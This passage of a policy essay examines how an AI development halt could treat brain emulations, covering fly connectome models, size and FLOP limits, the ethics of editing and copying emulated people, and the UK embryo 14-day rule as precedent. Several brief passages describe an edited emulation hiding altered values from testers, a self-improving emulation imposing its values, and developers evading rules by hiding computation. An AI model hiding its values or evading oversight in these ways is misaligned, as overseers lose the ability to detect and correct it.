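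dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V₀)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

Here vᵢ is the neuron's voltage and gᵢ is the input it has recently received. Without input, the voltage drifts back to its resting value V₀, −52 millivolts, over a time T of 20 milliseconds. The input itself fades faster, over a time τ of 5 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage returns to −52. Each time another neuron j fires, gᵢ jumps by

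wⱼᵢ = ±0.275 mV × (number of synapses from j to i)

with a plus sign if j excites other neurons and a minus sign if it inhibits them. The number 0.275 applies to every synapse in the brain and is the only free parameter. All the neurons are identical except for their connections. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

The simulated brain is silent until stimulated. When the team made its sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, activity spread in every run to MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis for feeding. After the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, activity reached MN9 in one run out of 100, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

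Shiu and colleagues then tested the model against living flies. They genetically altered chosen neurons so that light would switch them on or off, and watched whether the proboscis moved. In the largest test, they activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would extend the proboscis, and ten did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did.

More surprisingly, in a smaller test of the model, a group of taste neurons labelled Ir94e suppressed feeding, although earlier work had suggested that they attract flies to weak salt. As the model predicted, activating these neurons in real flies reduced their response to weak sugar but didn't stop them from responding to strong sugar.

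Overall, 91% of 164 predictions agreed with the experiments. That figure slightly overstates the model's predictive ability, because most neuron types in the large test have no effect on the proboscis, and always predicting "no movement" would have been right 87% of the time. Without that test, the model's accuracy was 84%, which is still remarkable for a model with one adjustable number.

Every neuron in the model starts out silent, so inhibiting it has no effect, and the model misses circuits that work by lifting inhibition from other neurons. It also leaves out hunger, learning and neuropeptides (slower chemical signals that travel beyond the synapse).

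### Eon's fly and the digital sphinx

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video shows a simulated fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes a more modest claim than the announcement, describing the project as an integration of published parts.

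The brain is Shiu and colleagues' model, and the body is NeuroMechFly, which has 87 joints in a physics simulator. The two exchange information every 15 milliseconds. Contact with sugar activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. Two descending neurons steer the body, a third sets its speed, and MN9 starts feeding. Descending neurons carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, and a real fly has more than 1,000 of them. Separate controllers, trained to imitate walking flies, move the legs. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. They also connected flyvis, the model of the fly's motion vision, but describe its present contribution as "decorative".

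Srinivas Turaga, a group leader at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*). Eon had not published enough detail for anyone to check this. Shiu partly agreed, saying the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

The criticism is strongest for the walking, which the controllers would produce with almost any steering signal. It is weaker for the feeding, because the sugar signal no longer activated MN9 when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the model's connections. Eon's fly therefore contains a partly tested brain model, but viewers can't tell from the video which movements depend on it.

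Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her team showed that realistic walking can be misleading. In a preprint, they described connecting the simulated connectome of a worm, which has no legs, to a fly's body, and called the result a digital sphinx. The body sends sensory signals to the worm's neurons, and an added artificial network translates the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's leg muscles. The team trained this network by deep reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for success and adjusts it to succeed more often. The fly body learned to walk realistically.

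Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who wasn't involved in the work, told The Transmitter that even about 300 neurons produce enough varied activity for deep learning to map onto a fly's legs. In effect, the trained network can use the worm only as a source of signals and learn to turn them into leg movements itself.

### The September 2026 demonstrations

The male fly connectome appeared as a free download on 3 September 2026. Two days later, Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, posted a video of the connectome controlling a fly in the game Minecraft. According to Huxiu's *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026), events in the game served as input, and human-designed rules turned the neural activity into actions.

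On 6 September, the software engineer Alex Wormuth began training a simulated fly to play Doom. Gizmodo (2026) reported that each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons and damage to the player stimulates two dopamine cells as reinforcement. On 7 September, Jessica Paquette posted a simulated fly playing Super Mario 64, in which Mario jumps and repeatedly bumps into walls. Paquette published the code and described it as "100% vibe coded with GPT Astra", meaning that an AI model had written all of it. Other people had simulated flies park cars, slice kebabs and trade cryptocurrency.

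Mineault looked for the source code of these projects and found that most of those he could check had no working loop from sensation to movement. The developer of a fly that played Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time to music, said that it was overtrained on one song and couldn't play others. It made little use of what it saw. Other developers had put a very flexible trained network on top of the connectome, so the added network could produce most of the behavior, as in the sphinx. Mineault regards a full loop through an intact connectome as an unsolved research problem, but he thinks the new map will help because it includes the nerve cord, which carries signals between brain and body. The map behind Shiu and colleagues' model lacked the nerve cord.

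### Why behaviour can't earn an exemption

If a halt exempted any model that behaves like the animal it copies, the sphinx would qualify as a model of a fly. So might a virtual fly from Janelia, whose controller is a network trained on the movements of real flies and needs no connectome. An AI developer could satisfy such a rule by training an ordinary network to imitate an animal and attaching any connectome to it.

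Behaviour is a better basis for limits than for exemptions. A regulator assessing whether a system is dangerous should look at what it can do, and it hardly matters which part does it. But a laboratory that asks for special treatment because its model copies a brain should have to show that the copied part produces the behaviour. Cowley suggests a simple control in which the connectome is replaced with a randomly connected one to see whether the behaviour persists. The added network would need retraining for each version, because otherwise the random connectome would fail just because the added network didn't fit it.

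The scrambled-wiring control can expose a sphinx, but a model can pass it without being an emulation. The network that Cho and colleagues trained to add numbers also did much worse with scrambled wiring, and it is clearly not a copy of a fly's mind.

### The mouse

Nobody has built a model of a whole mouse. The foundation models trained on mouse recordings predict the activity of visual neurons without reproducing their circuits. In 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese partners took a more mechanistic approach, simulating an entire mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. They had no connectome of the cortex, so they generated the wiring from data on how cell types and regions tend to connect.

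A whole-mouse model would first need a map of the animal's actual wiring. The McGovern Institute estimates that a mouse map is 10 to 15 years away, and the project that Januszewski and Jain describe as under way covers only part of the brain. Researchers would then have to set the model's free parameters. Flyvis could learn its missing values from a task because biologists knew what its circuit does. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, points out that biologists don't know this for most circuits in a whole brain. Shiu and colleagues' shortcut of using one constant for every synapse is also less promising in a mouse, where learning shapes much more of the brain's function. To behave like a mouse, the model would also need a spinal cord, a body, internal states such as hunger, and synapses that change.

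### What a size limit would exempt

A limit of one million neurons would exempt every worm and fly model but not a model of a whole mouse. The limit becomes a problem when artificial networks are measured on the same scale. For two language models, the table counts the units in the feed-forward layers, which are ordinary artificial neurons.

| System | Neurons or units |
|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | About 300 |
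| Largest mapped piece of human cortex | 16,000 |
| Largest mapped piece of mouse cortex | 120,000 |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,700 |
| Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023 | 352,000 |
| GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model of 2020 | 4.7 million |
| Mouse, whole brain | 70 million |
| Human, whole brain | 86 billion |

Llama 2 7B would fall under the limit, and any limit high enough to allow a mouse would also allow GPT-3. Counting connections works better for small brains, since the fly map has 125 million connections and Llama 2 7B has nearly seven billion weights. Even so, size can't show that a project is an emulation. It is useful only for deciding how strictly to treat a project that already qualifies as one on other grounds.

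Both mapped pieces of cortex have fewer neurons than a fly's nervous system, so a neuron limit would exempt them, and a laboratory could build a large brain from exempt pieces. The rule would therefore have to count connected models together and cover anything else a developer attaches to them. Otherwise someone could connect a large language model to a model of a worm's 300 neurons and declare only the worm model.

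With those repairs, the three animals could have different statuses:

- **Worm models** could be exempt because of their size, even if they learn. AI developers might borrow ideas from them, but no plausible worm is dangerous in itself, and licensing every student project would cost more than it prevented.
- **Fly models** could be exempt until they learn, meaning until experience changes their synapses as they run. Shiu and colleagues' model would qualify, and so would Eon's brain model. Its walking controllers would fall under the ordinary rules for AI training.
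- **Mouse models** could need a licence once they cover a large part of the brain. Smaller models with fixed synapses could follow the rule for flies.

The condition on flies is the most debatable. Schons counts learning among the requirements for an emulation, so the condition would exempt incomplete flies and regulate the first complete one. An emulated fly that learned only as flies do would still pose no threat. Its learning rule deserves a closer look because it might work in other networks, but a short review of that learning rule would address the concern better than a ban on the fly. If Wormuth's program lets the dopamine signal change synapses, the condition would already cover a hobbyist's fly.

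### Open data and enforcement

No inspector could have found Wormuth, because the fly connectome is already on an unknown number of private computers and an ordinary laptop can run a simple model of it. Updating 127,400 neurons 10,000 times for each simulated second, at around ten operations per update, takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP. This is far below the estimate scaled down from Schons's human figure, because the model's neurons are simpler and its synapses need computing only when a neuron fires.

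Skill isn't much of a barrier either. The blog post *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes rebuilding part of Eon's fly in about three days from public connectome code, although Eon had kept its own code private. Paquette's project suggests that an AI model can now write much of what such a hobbyist needs. A halt on new AI models wouldn't remove the existing ones.

A limit on worm or fly models would therefore bind almost nobody except universities and companies, which have funders and reputations to protect. This is another reason to exempt these models, since people would take the rest of a halt less seriously if thousands were harmlessly breaking one of its rules. Research grants could require recipients to report fly models that learn, though regulators would have to accept that this requirement would not cover private experiments.

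Unlike the worm and the fly, the mouse doesn't yet have a complete brain map. Producing one will take a few large, visible projects with microscopes and data centres, so a regulator could attach conditions before anyone releases it. Open release has helped fly research, and restricting a mouse map would slow the scientists who most need it. But by Schons's figures, a whole mouse model would need only about 16 GPUs. If the complete map were already public, a licensing rule would reach only the laboratories that chose to apply for a licence.

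## Editing and training a running human emulation

No human emulation exists, so everything written about training or editing one is a thought experiment. A halt on AI development would still need rules for both, because Soares's plan depends on emulating trusted people and then making them more intelligent.

Developers usually train a language model first and keep its parameters fixed while people use it. But an emulation with plasticity would alter its own parameters whenever it formed a memory. A law that treats any optimisation of parameters as training might apply to it for as long as it ran.

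### When remembering counts as training

Schons's figure of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second assumes that the program updates every synapse at every time step. A more efficient program would update a synapse only when a spike reached it, and might need between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP per second even with plasticity. If every operation counted as training, the emulation would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within weeks:

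10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁸ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days

10²⁴ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 39 days

It would pass 10²² FLOP, where approval becomes necessary, in its first three to nine hours.

Regulators could count only the operations that change synapses. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses. If a spike reaches each one about once a second and the learning rule takes 100 operations, learning uses 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and the emulation could run for about 22 months before reaching the limit. But under some theories of memory, the program must track the calcium level at every synapse. At eight operations per update, updating each level 100 times a second would reach the limit in 12 weeks, and updating it 10,000 times a second would reach the limit in 20 hours. How long an emulation of the same person could legally run would therefore depend on how the engineers wrote the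 program.

The monitoring rules in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would also have odd effects on an emulated person. The treaty's technical agency could request checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model, and pause a training run that shows worrying abilities or behaviour. Requesting a checkpoint of an emulation would give the agency a copy of someone's mind, and pausing the run would suspend that person's life. The laboratory could avoid this by switching plasticity off, but the emulation would then resemble a patient with severe amnesia, able to hold a conversation but not to remember it the next day.

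### Whether an emulation is a person

These effects matter morally only if the emulation can be harmed. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that an AI with no morally relevant difference from humans deserves similar moral consideration, and that such AIs are possible. An accurate emulation is a strong candidate for such an AI because it copies the workings of a human brain. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) cites an objection from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum that consciousness may depend on features of the brain's hardware, such as the exchange of information between electrical and chemical signals. If so, an emulation without those features might feel nothing.

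Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, reply that certainty isn't necessary. They consider it unreasonable to assign less than a 1% chance that a human emulation has interests like ours, and note that society doesn't let airlines impose risks nearly that high. Their percentages are judgements, but their argument relies only on the lowest one.

In a 2014 paper, Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked when it is right to "kill" or "revive" an emulation and what it means to delete one copy while others keep running, according to the publisher's summary, *Can software suffer?* (2014). In a talk described in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he suggested assuming that an emulation might have the same mental processes as the original.

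Sandberg also pointed out that anyone with access to the computer could erase, change or secretly copy an emulated person. According to Chomanski, Sandberg proposed giving emulated people strict privacy, and legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, perhaps with encryption. These protections would conflict with a halt, because inspectors who couldn't see inside the program couldn't tell whether an emulated person was learning or being edited.

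Chomanski doubts that officials would protect emulations any more reliably than their creators would. He suggests letting emulated people hire competing protection firms or choose their own citizenship. But running an emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour, so few emulated people could pay for their own computing, let alone a protection firm. Free choice of citizenship would also let a company move its emulations to whichever country restricted editing least, so a halt would need the same minimum protections everywhere.

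### An emulation built during a halt

In Bradley and Saad's main example, governments ban AI more advanced than an imaginary GPT-7 after a series of disasters in the late 2030s. By 2080, a company called OpenMind is building Emma, an emulation averaged from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. This is legal because Emma doesn't exceed GPT-7 on the law's benchmarks.

Emma starts out incoherent, and OpenMind adjusts her by trial and error for the equivalent of millions of years of brain activity. Once she can think clearly, safety rules require the company to test her. It stages false escapes, erases her memory when she chooses badly, and induces fear or stress whenever she has unwanted thoughts. It also deletes many copies of her. Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in this treatment, including destruction, deception, brainwashing and stunting (holding back her abilities for other people's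 benefit).

The paper considers several defences. OpenMind might give Emma enough pleasure to make up for the harm, but she would still have been wronged, and the pleasure would do nothing for the deleted copies. The company might shape her so that she consents, but she couldn't have consented to the process that shaped her.

The scale of the story is unrealistic. One stage fits ten million years of experience into less than two calendar years. If each copy ran at five times natural speed, that would take more than a million copies and, at 20,000 GPUs each, over 20 billion GPUs. Bradley and Saad say that Emma's case isn't a prediction, and most of the wrongs would be just as serious with one copy. Their example shows a risk in drafting a halt, since rules that require an emulation to pass the same safety tests as an AI could oblige its makers to mistreat it.

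### Six operations

A better rule would separate the things that a laboratory might do with an emulated person.

| Operation | Closest comparison | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | Education | Exempt changes made by the emulation's own plasticity |
| Repairing scan errors | Medicine | Allow repairs that bring it closer to measured human brains |
| Running faster | Longer working hours | Cap the speed |
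| Editing to raise ability | Enhancement, or AI development if repeated | Ban, or license each edit |
| Copying and selecting the best copies | Breeding and AI development | Count all copies as one training run, and ban selection by performance |
| Distilling into a smaller network | AI development | Apply the ordinary limits on AI training |

The exemption for an emulation's ordinary learning can't be a FLOP allowance. Emulating eighty years of life would take about 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the draft treaty's limit, and an AI developer could do a great deal with the same amount. The exemption should therefore depend on what changes the synapses. If the emulation's own plasticity changes them in response to experience, the process is education, however much computing it takes. The exemption would have to cover only one continuing person, because a developer could otherwise teach a million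 copies and keep the best.

Repairs to the first human emulation will be hard to judge because it will probably be generic, with no healthy original to compare it with. The best available standard is the range found in ordinary human brains. A change that brings the emulation back into that range is a repair, while a change that engineers choose because it improves test scores is an edit.

Even repairs may harm someone, since each failed version could be a suffering person who cannot consent. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, quoted in Gizmodo, compared the first conscious machines to infants whom scientists deliberately create with mental disabilities in order to study them. Laboratories could reduce this risk by correcting as much as possible in small pieces of tissue before running a whole brain.

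**Running faster** does not change a person's abilities or aims, though it gives them more time to learn. Delays in passing signals between chips would probably limit an emulation to about five times natural speed. A cap at natural speed would not deprive an emulation of anything other people have. Sandberg worried that an emulation running too slowly couldn't take part in ordinary society, so a fair rule would also set a minimum speed.

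### Copying and selection

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how a company could save an emulation at its most alert, make a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. The company could also teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them, and use the best as the template for the next generation. Altering the software to imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes would leave most copies impaired or mentally ill, but the company could delete those and keep the few that improved.

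This is an evolutionary search with people as the candidates. Each copy only has to learn, so an exemption for ordinary learning would cover the whole search unless regulators counted the copies together. If every operation counted, a thousand copies would together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 17 to 56 minutes.

Shulman's deeper worry is that an unregulated market could favour emulations willing to die for their group of copies. Such copies would be more productive than those that wanted to live, and could outbid them for computing. He calls such a group a superorganism. Some people might join one willingly. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere.

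Superorganisms might also fight differently. Shulman imagines a first strike that would destroy an enemy but provoke retaliation that would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would find this disastrous, but a superorganism could treat the losses as routine and make new copies.

He also sees benefits, including some that would support a halt. Rival governments could have copies of loyal emulations inspect each other's territory, then return the inspectors to an earlier saved state so that they couldn't pass on military secrets. This would help enforce a treaty, but it would require regularly erasing the inspectors' memories, which Bradley and Saad would count among the wrongs.

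The market part of the argument depends on cheap emulations. At $40,000 an hour per copy, running a million copies for one hour would cost $40 billion, so mass selection is unlikely to be the first problem. Selecting among a few dozen copies would be affordable much sooner, and a government might pay for it if it expected a military advantage.

### Editing, and what might change

Shulman reports two dangers that the philosopher Nick Bostrom identified. In the first, an emulation finds a way to make itself more intelligent, uses the added intelligence to find further improvements, and eventually imposes bad values on the world. In the second, competition among emulations gradually removes happiness, humour and even conscious experience because they don't help anyone win. Shulman expects competition to force risky edits on everyone, even edits likely to alter their values, and thinks the resulting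 population might have "quite inhuman values".

These dangers weaken the argument that an emulation is safe because it begins with human motives. Editing is the most direct way to carry out Soares's plan. If the edits also changed what those people cared about, the plan would lose its main advantage over AI built from scratch. Testing might reveal the change, but a more intelligent person would be better at hiding it.

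Bradley and Saad, by contrast, object to stunting. They argue that it would be wrong to limit Emma's ability to improve herself or modify her own values, since similar limits on a human would be wrong. This is convincing for ordinary learning and reflection, but much less so for software edits, because nobody else can rewrite their own brain. A law could let emulated people study, change their minds and grow wiser while forbidding edits that raise their abilities, and they would be no worse off in this respect than anyone else.

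The two concerns mostly apply to different operations. Preventing a person from learning would be a grave harm, while the greatest risk to human aims comes from editing and selection. The concerns overlap in very long lives, because no human has learned continuously for 500 years and nobody knows whether human values would survive it. Resetting the person would prevent their values from drifting but destroy centuries of memories. A regulator would do better to limit the emulation's power over others than its memory.

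Shulman recommends shaping early emulations through careful selection, testing and cultivation, which sounds much like what OpenMind did to Emma. The laboratory might get much of the benefit without the wrongs by choosing its volunteers carefully before scanning them. Deleting a disappointing copy may be killing a person, whereas rejecting a volunteer is like turning down a job applicant.

### Distilling a person into a smaller network

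Distillation trains a small network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. An emulation's owner would have a strong reason to try it because the full model is expensive to run. By some estimates, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match what a human brain does, hundreds of times less than an emulation needs. The draft treaty's H100-equivalent is almost exactly this fast. If distillation could reduce the computation to that level, a human-level network might run on one or a few chips, and a laboratory can keep 16 without declaring them.

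Nobody knows whether a small network could learn to imitate an emulated person. It could probably learn how the person reacts over the next few seconds. Learning how their beliefs would change over years is much harder, and producing the training examples might require the emulated person to live through those years again and again.

A model distilled from an emulation wouldn't itself be an emulation, because it would match only the person's behaviour. As with a language model trained on someone's diary, there would be no special reason to think it shared that person's motives. A halt on AI development should therefore treat distillation as AI training. The computing used to run the emulation should also count towards the training total. Otherwise, a developer could do most of the computation in the exempt emulation and report only a small training run.

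### Metzinger's proposed ban

*Artificial suffering* (Metzinger, 2021) proposes a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks" artificial consciousness outside biological systems. The ban would stop work on editing and training running emulations before it started. Metzinger starts from a principle he calls pathocentrism, which gives moral standing only to sentient beings. Researchers might create such beings without realising it, then copy their suffering on an enormous scale. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) also discusses pathocentrism.

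The proposed ban doesn't single out emulation, but Chomanski notes that the arguments behind it apply to any method of creating artificial consciousness. Anyone who thought a human emulation might be conscious would knowingly risk creating consciousness by running it. The same could be true of animal emulations. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes Sandberg's view that pinching the tail of an emulated mouse would be as cruel as pinching a real one's. A strict regulator might include flies, and the ban would then stop much of the field's current work. Segmentation and connectome mapping could continue, since neither involves running an emulation.

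Removing the capacity to suffer to address Metzinger's worry could disrupt an emulation's behaviour, which pain helps to regulate. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* doubts that anything could do the same job without suffering. Bradley and Saad add that disabling Emma's pain centre would probably impair her in other ways. Such an edit would also make the emulation less like the human original whose motives people wanted to preserve.

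*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) rejects Metzinger's argument as unsound and says it rests on a category error. Chomanski objects to outright bans because they would give up the benefits of emulation and might create a black market. He considers licensing creators, monitoring them and punishing abuse instead, but doubts that a single central authority would do any of this reliably, so he favours competing protectors.

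Metzinger's ban would conflict with a halt on AI meant to give emulation time to develop. On Schons's optimistic dates, the ban would expire soon after the first human emulation could otherwise have appeared. The ban would probably delay human emulation by more than that gap, because researchers would also have to postpone the mouse emulations that come first. Bradley and Saad suggest halting both advanced AI and emulation until there is a plan for treating such minds well, but they admit this may be unrealistic.

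A ban on creating human emulations has an advantage over later restrictions because it harms no existing emulated person. Once an emulation is running, the authorities might wrong someone by stopping it, freezing its memory or deleting it. A halt that permits emulation research should therefore settle the rights of emulated people before anyone runs the first emulation.

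## Embryo research in the United Kingdom and the 14-day rule

British lawmakers faced a comparable problem with human embryos in the 1980s. Doctors wanted to experiment on embryos to improve in vitro fertilisation (IVF), while opponents thought an embryo in a dish deserved the same protection as any other human. Parliament's compromise, the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, makes it a crime to do embryo research without a licence and sets a point beyond which no licence can allow it. The compromise has lasted more than 35 years, during which scientists have twice created something the Act's drafters hadn't foreseen.

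### What the Act forbids and permits

The section headed *Activities governed by the Act* prohibits creating an embryo without a licence. It also prohibits keeping or using one without a licence, with narrow exceptions for fertility treatment. The most important activity that no licence can authorise is keeping or using an embryo after the primitive streak appears. The streak is a faint line of cells that marks where the body will form. The law treats it as appearing no later than the end of 14 days, counted from the day the process of creating the embryo began and excluding any time the embryo was frozen. The limit is therefore the streak or 14 days, whichever comes first.

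Someone who does embryo research without a licence faces up to two years in prison. Keeping an embryo past the 14-day limit carries up to ten years, with or without a licence. Knowingly giving false information in a licence application is also a crime. A licence holder who took all reasonable steps to obey the law has a defence.

The Act created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics and research laboratories. Under rules Parliament rewrote in the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*, a research project must pass two tests. The HFEA must consider the work necessary or desirable for a listed purpose, such as treating infertility, understanding miscarriage or developing treatments for serious disease. It must also be satisfied that the research needs embryos, so it should refuse a laboratory that could get the same answer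 from mouse cells. Each licence covers a named project and lasts at most three years.

Regulations in 2001 added serious disease and stem cell therapies to the list of purposes, according to the official notes to the 2008 Act. The 2008 Act added medical conditions that are not diseases, such as damaged nerve tissue, and research that might only later lead to a treatment. Almost any competent embryo experiment would satisfy one purpose on the current list, "increasing knowledge about the development of embryos", so in practice the necessity test and the time limit restrict researchers more than the list does.

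### Why 14 days

The 14-day limit came from a committee of inquiry that the government set up in 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its sixteen members disagreed at first, according to *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule*, published by the Progress Educational Trust, a fertility and genetics charity. They soon accepted that IVF could not improve without embryo research, and then had to decide where the research should stop.

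Warnock later described in BBVA OpenMind's *Ethics and Embryology* how one member of her committee, the biologist Anne McLaren, taught the others what happens in the first two weeks. At first the embryo is a loose collection of cells, any of which might become skin or muscle, and some of which will end up in the placenta instead of the body. This changes at about day 14, when the primitive streak appears. Until then the embryo can also still split into twins, so it is hard to argue that it is already one particular individual. In *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, Franklin (2019) dates the choice of the streak as the limit to a meeting on 9 November 1983.

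The primitive streak gave the committee a biological reason for the limit, and stating the limit in days made it enforceable. An inspector can check a count of days from the laboratory's records, but would have to see an embryo at the right moment to judge its stage. *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (BioEdge, 2026) quotes Warnock as saying that "everyone can count up to 14" and that anyone can keep records and check them. The choice of 14 was partly arbitrary, as she admitted, because nothing in the biology makes an experiment acceptable on day 14 and wrong on day 15. She denied, however, that the committee had picked it at random.

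The rule was also easy to accept. Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, points out in the Science Media Centre's *Expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* that nobody at the time could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than a few days. She wonders whether the rule was ever a moral constraint, or only a signal to the public that some things were off limits.

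For its first 25 years, the 14-day rule stopped little if any research, because scientists could not keep embryos alive that long. In 2016, researchers kept embryos alive for 13 days, according to PET's *The 14-day rule for human embryonic research in the UK*. Laboratories now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, not because the embryos would die anyway, according to *Key Messages*, a June 2026 briefing from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent ethics body. The rule has therefore spent roughly a decade stopping experiments that scientists wanted to do, and Parliament has not changed it.

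### One licence, from application to result

In September 2015, Kathy Niakan, a developmental biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, asked the HFEA for permission to edit the genes of human embryos. Her laboratory already had a research licence, so she applied to renew it with genome editing added. She wanted to switch off single genes with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to see which ones an embryo needs in its first week.

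With one exception, a treatment licence can't authorise changing the DNA of an embryo's cells, but the 2008 Act's rules for research licences contain no such ban. The HFEA could therefore consider the application under its ordinary tests. The purpose was easy to establish because the work concerned infertility and miscarriage. Niakan also had to show that mouse embryos could not be used instead, and argued that human embryos use some genes differently.

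Before the HFEA's licence committee decides on a research application, an outside scientist reviews the proposal and inspectors visit the laboratory. The committee approved Niakan's application on 1 February 2016, less than five months after she submitted it. It added a condition that no editing could begin until a research ethics committee had also agreed.

The embryos were donated by IVF patients who had finished treatment and no longer needed them. Under the HFEA's current *Revised standard licence conditions* (2022), donors must learn what the research involves before they consent. The laboratory must keep its records for a set period and supply specified information with any embryo it passes to another licence holder. An inspector can use these records to follow an embryo from donor to disposal.

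Niakan's team published its first results in 2017. The team had edited 41 embryos to disable a gene called OCT4, and stopped the experiment after seven days, half the legal limit. Without the gene, human embryos mostly failed to form a blastocyst, the hollow ball of cells that implants in the womb. Mouse embryos can form one without the gene, so the result supported the claim on which the licence depended, that the team could not have learned this from mice.

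### Cloned embryos and the meaning of "embryo"

The 1990 Act originally defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". This definition seemed adequate while every known embryo came from an egg and a sperm. In 1996, researchers in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep by cell nuclear replacement. They replaced an egg's nucleus with one from an adult cell and made the egg develop. This method uses no sperm, so fertilisation never happens.

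The government had assumed that the Act covered human embryos made by cloning. A minister told the House of Lords that, on that reading, scientists could clone embryos to study disease, but only under an HFEA licence (Hansard, *HL Deb 26 November 2001*). Bruno Quintavalle of the Pro-Life Alliance, which opposed embryo research, argued in court that the Act did not apply, and on 15 November 2001 the High Court agreed. The HFEA had planned to prevent the birth of cloned babies by refusing to license any attempt, but after the ruling nobody needed a licence.

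Parliament responded with the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001*, which became law 19 days after the judgment and made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created by any method other than fertilisation. The Act did not regulate cloned embryos that stayed in the laboratory, so on the High Court's reading anyone could still create them and keep them for as long as they survived. The Court of Appeal closed that gap in January 2002, 64 days after the High Court's judgment, and the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, upheld its decision in March 2003.

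The Lords argued from the Act's purpose. According to the case summary *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, they held that Parliament meant to protect live human embryos outside the body, however they were made. They read the words "where fertilisation is complete" as setting when the protection began, rather than limiting it to fertilised embryos. Lord Bingham added that reading statutes too literally would force drafters to provide for every contingency, and might still defeat Parliament's purpose.

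Emily Jackson, a legal scholar who was then a member of the HFEA, explained in PET's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning* that judges may not ask what Parliament would have wanted if it had foreseen cloning, because that would be making law. The Lords instead asked what Parliament had not intended. Parliament could not have meant to exclude embryos made without fertilisation, since it had not occurred to anyone that these were possible.

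PET's commentary *Shoddy judgement from law lords* objected that the judges had dismissed the difference between sexual and asexual reproduction, and that their reading would cover whatever embryologists invented next. Critics could also cite the 1990 Act's original ban on replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell, but it is weak evidence that Parliament meant to leave Dolly's method unregulated. Parliament had evidently thought about one kind of cloning, but the ban applied to cells of an existing embryo, while Dolly's makers started with an unfertilised egg.

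Jackson welcomed the result but expected more such cases, and warned that scientific progress might strain the Act's wording "beyond breaking point". In 2007 the Select Committee on Science and Technology's *Fifth Report* noted that several legal challenges had centred on the interpretation of the Act. The following year Parliament rewrote the Act's definition of an embryo, removing the reference to completed fertilisation and adding eggs undergoing "any other process capable of resulting in an embryo". Ministers can now extend the definition by regulation when science changes, though not to anything that contains non-human DNA.

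### Embryo models grown from stem cells

The new definition was not written with eggless embryos in mind. Under the right conditions, stem cells organise themselves into structures that closely resemble early embryos. In 2023, Jacob Hanna's team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel reported human embryo models that had grown for about eight days and looked like embryos of about 14 days.

Such a model begins with stem cells, so the clause about eggs doesn't cover it. The 1990 Act could cover it only as "a live human embryo", a term the Act doesn't explain. A court that followed the Lords' approach would probably count a model as an embryo if it could grow into a baby. Scientists do not think that present models can, but testing this directly would mean placing one in a womb, which would be unethical. If the models are not embryos in law, the section that bans placing unapproved embryos in a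 woman doesn't cover them either.

Ministers could use their power to declare the models embryos, but the 14-day limit would make little sense for them. Hanna's models looked like day-14 embryos after just over half that time, and other models imitate a later stage without passing through the earlier ones. A limit counted in days would let some models develop further than the law allows any embryo to. If the law relied on the primitive streak instead, it could ban certain models almost as soon as they formed.

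In July 2024, PET and researchers at the University of Cambridge published a voluntary code for this work. Researchers submit their projects to an oversight committee and agree never to place a model in the womb of a woman or an animal. The code has no equivalent of the 14-day rule. Instead, each team must propose and justify a time limit for its own experiment. In 2025, the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, similarly recommended oversight of all three-dimensional models and a ban on growing them to the point where they might survive on their own.

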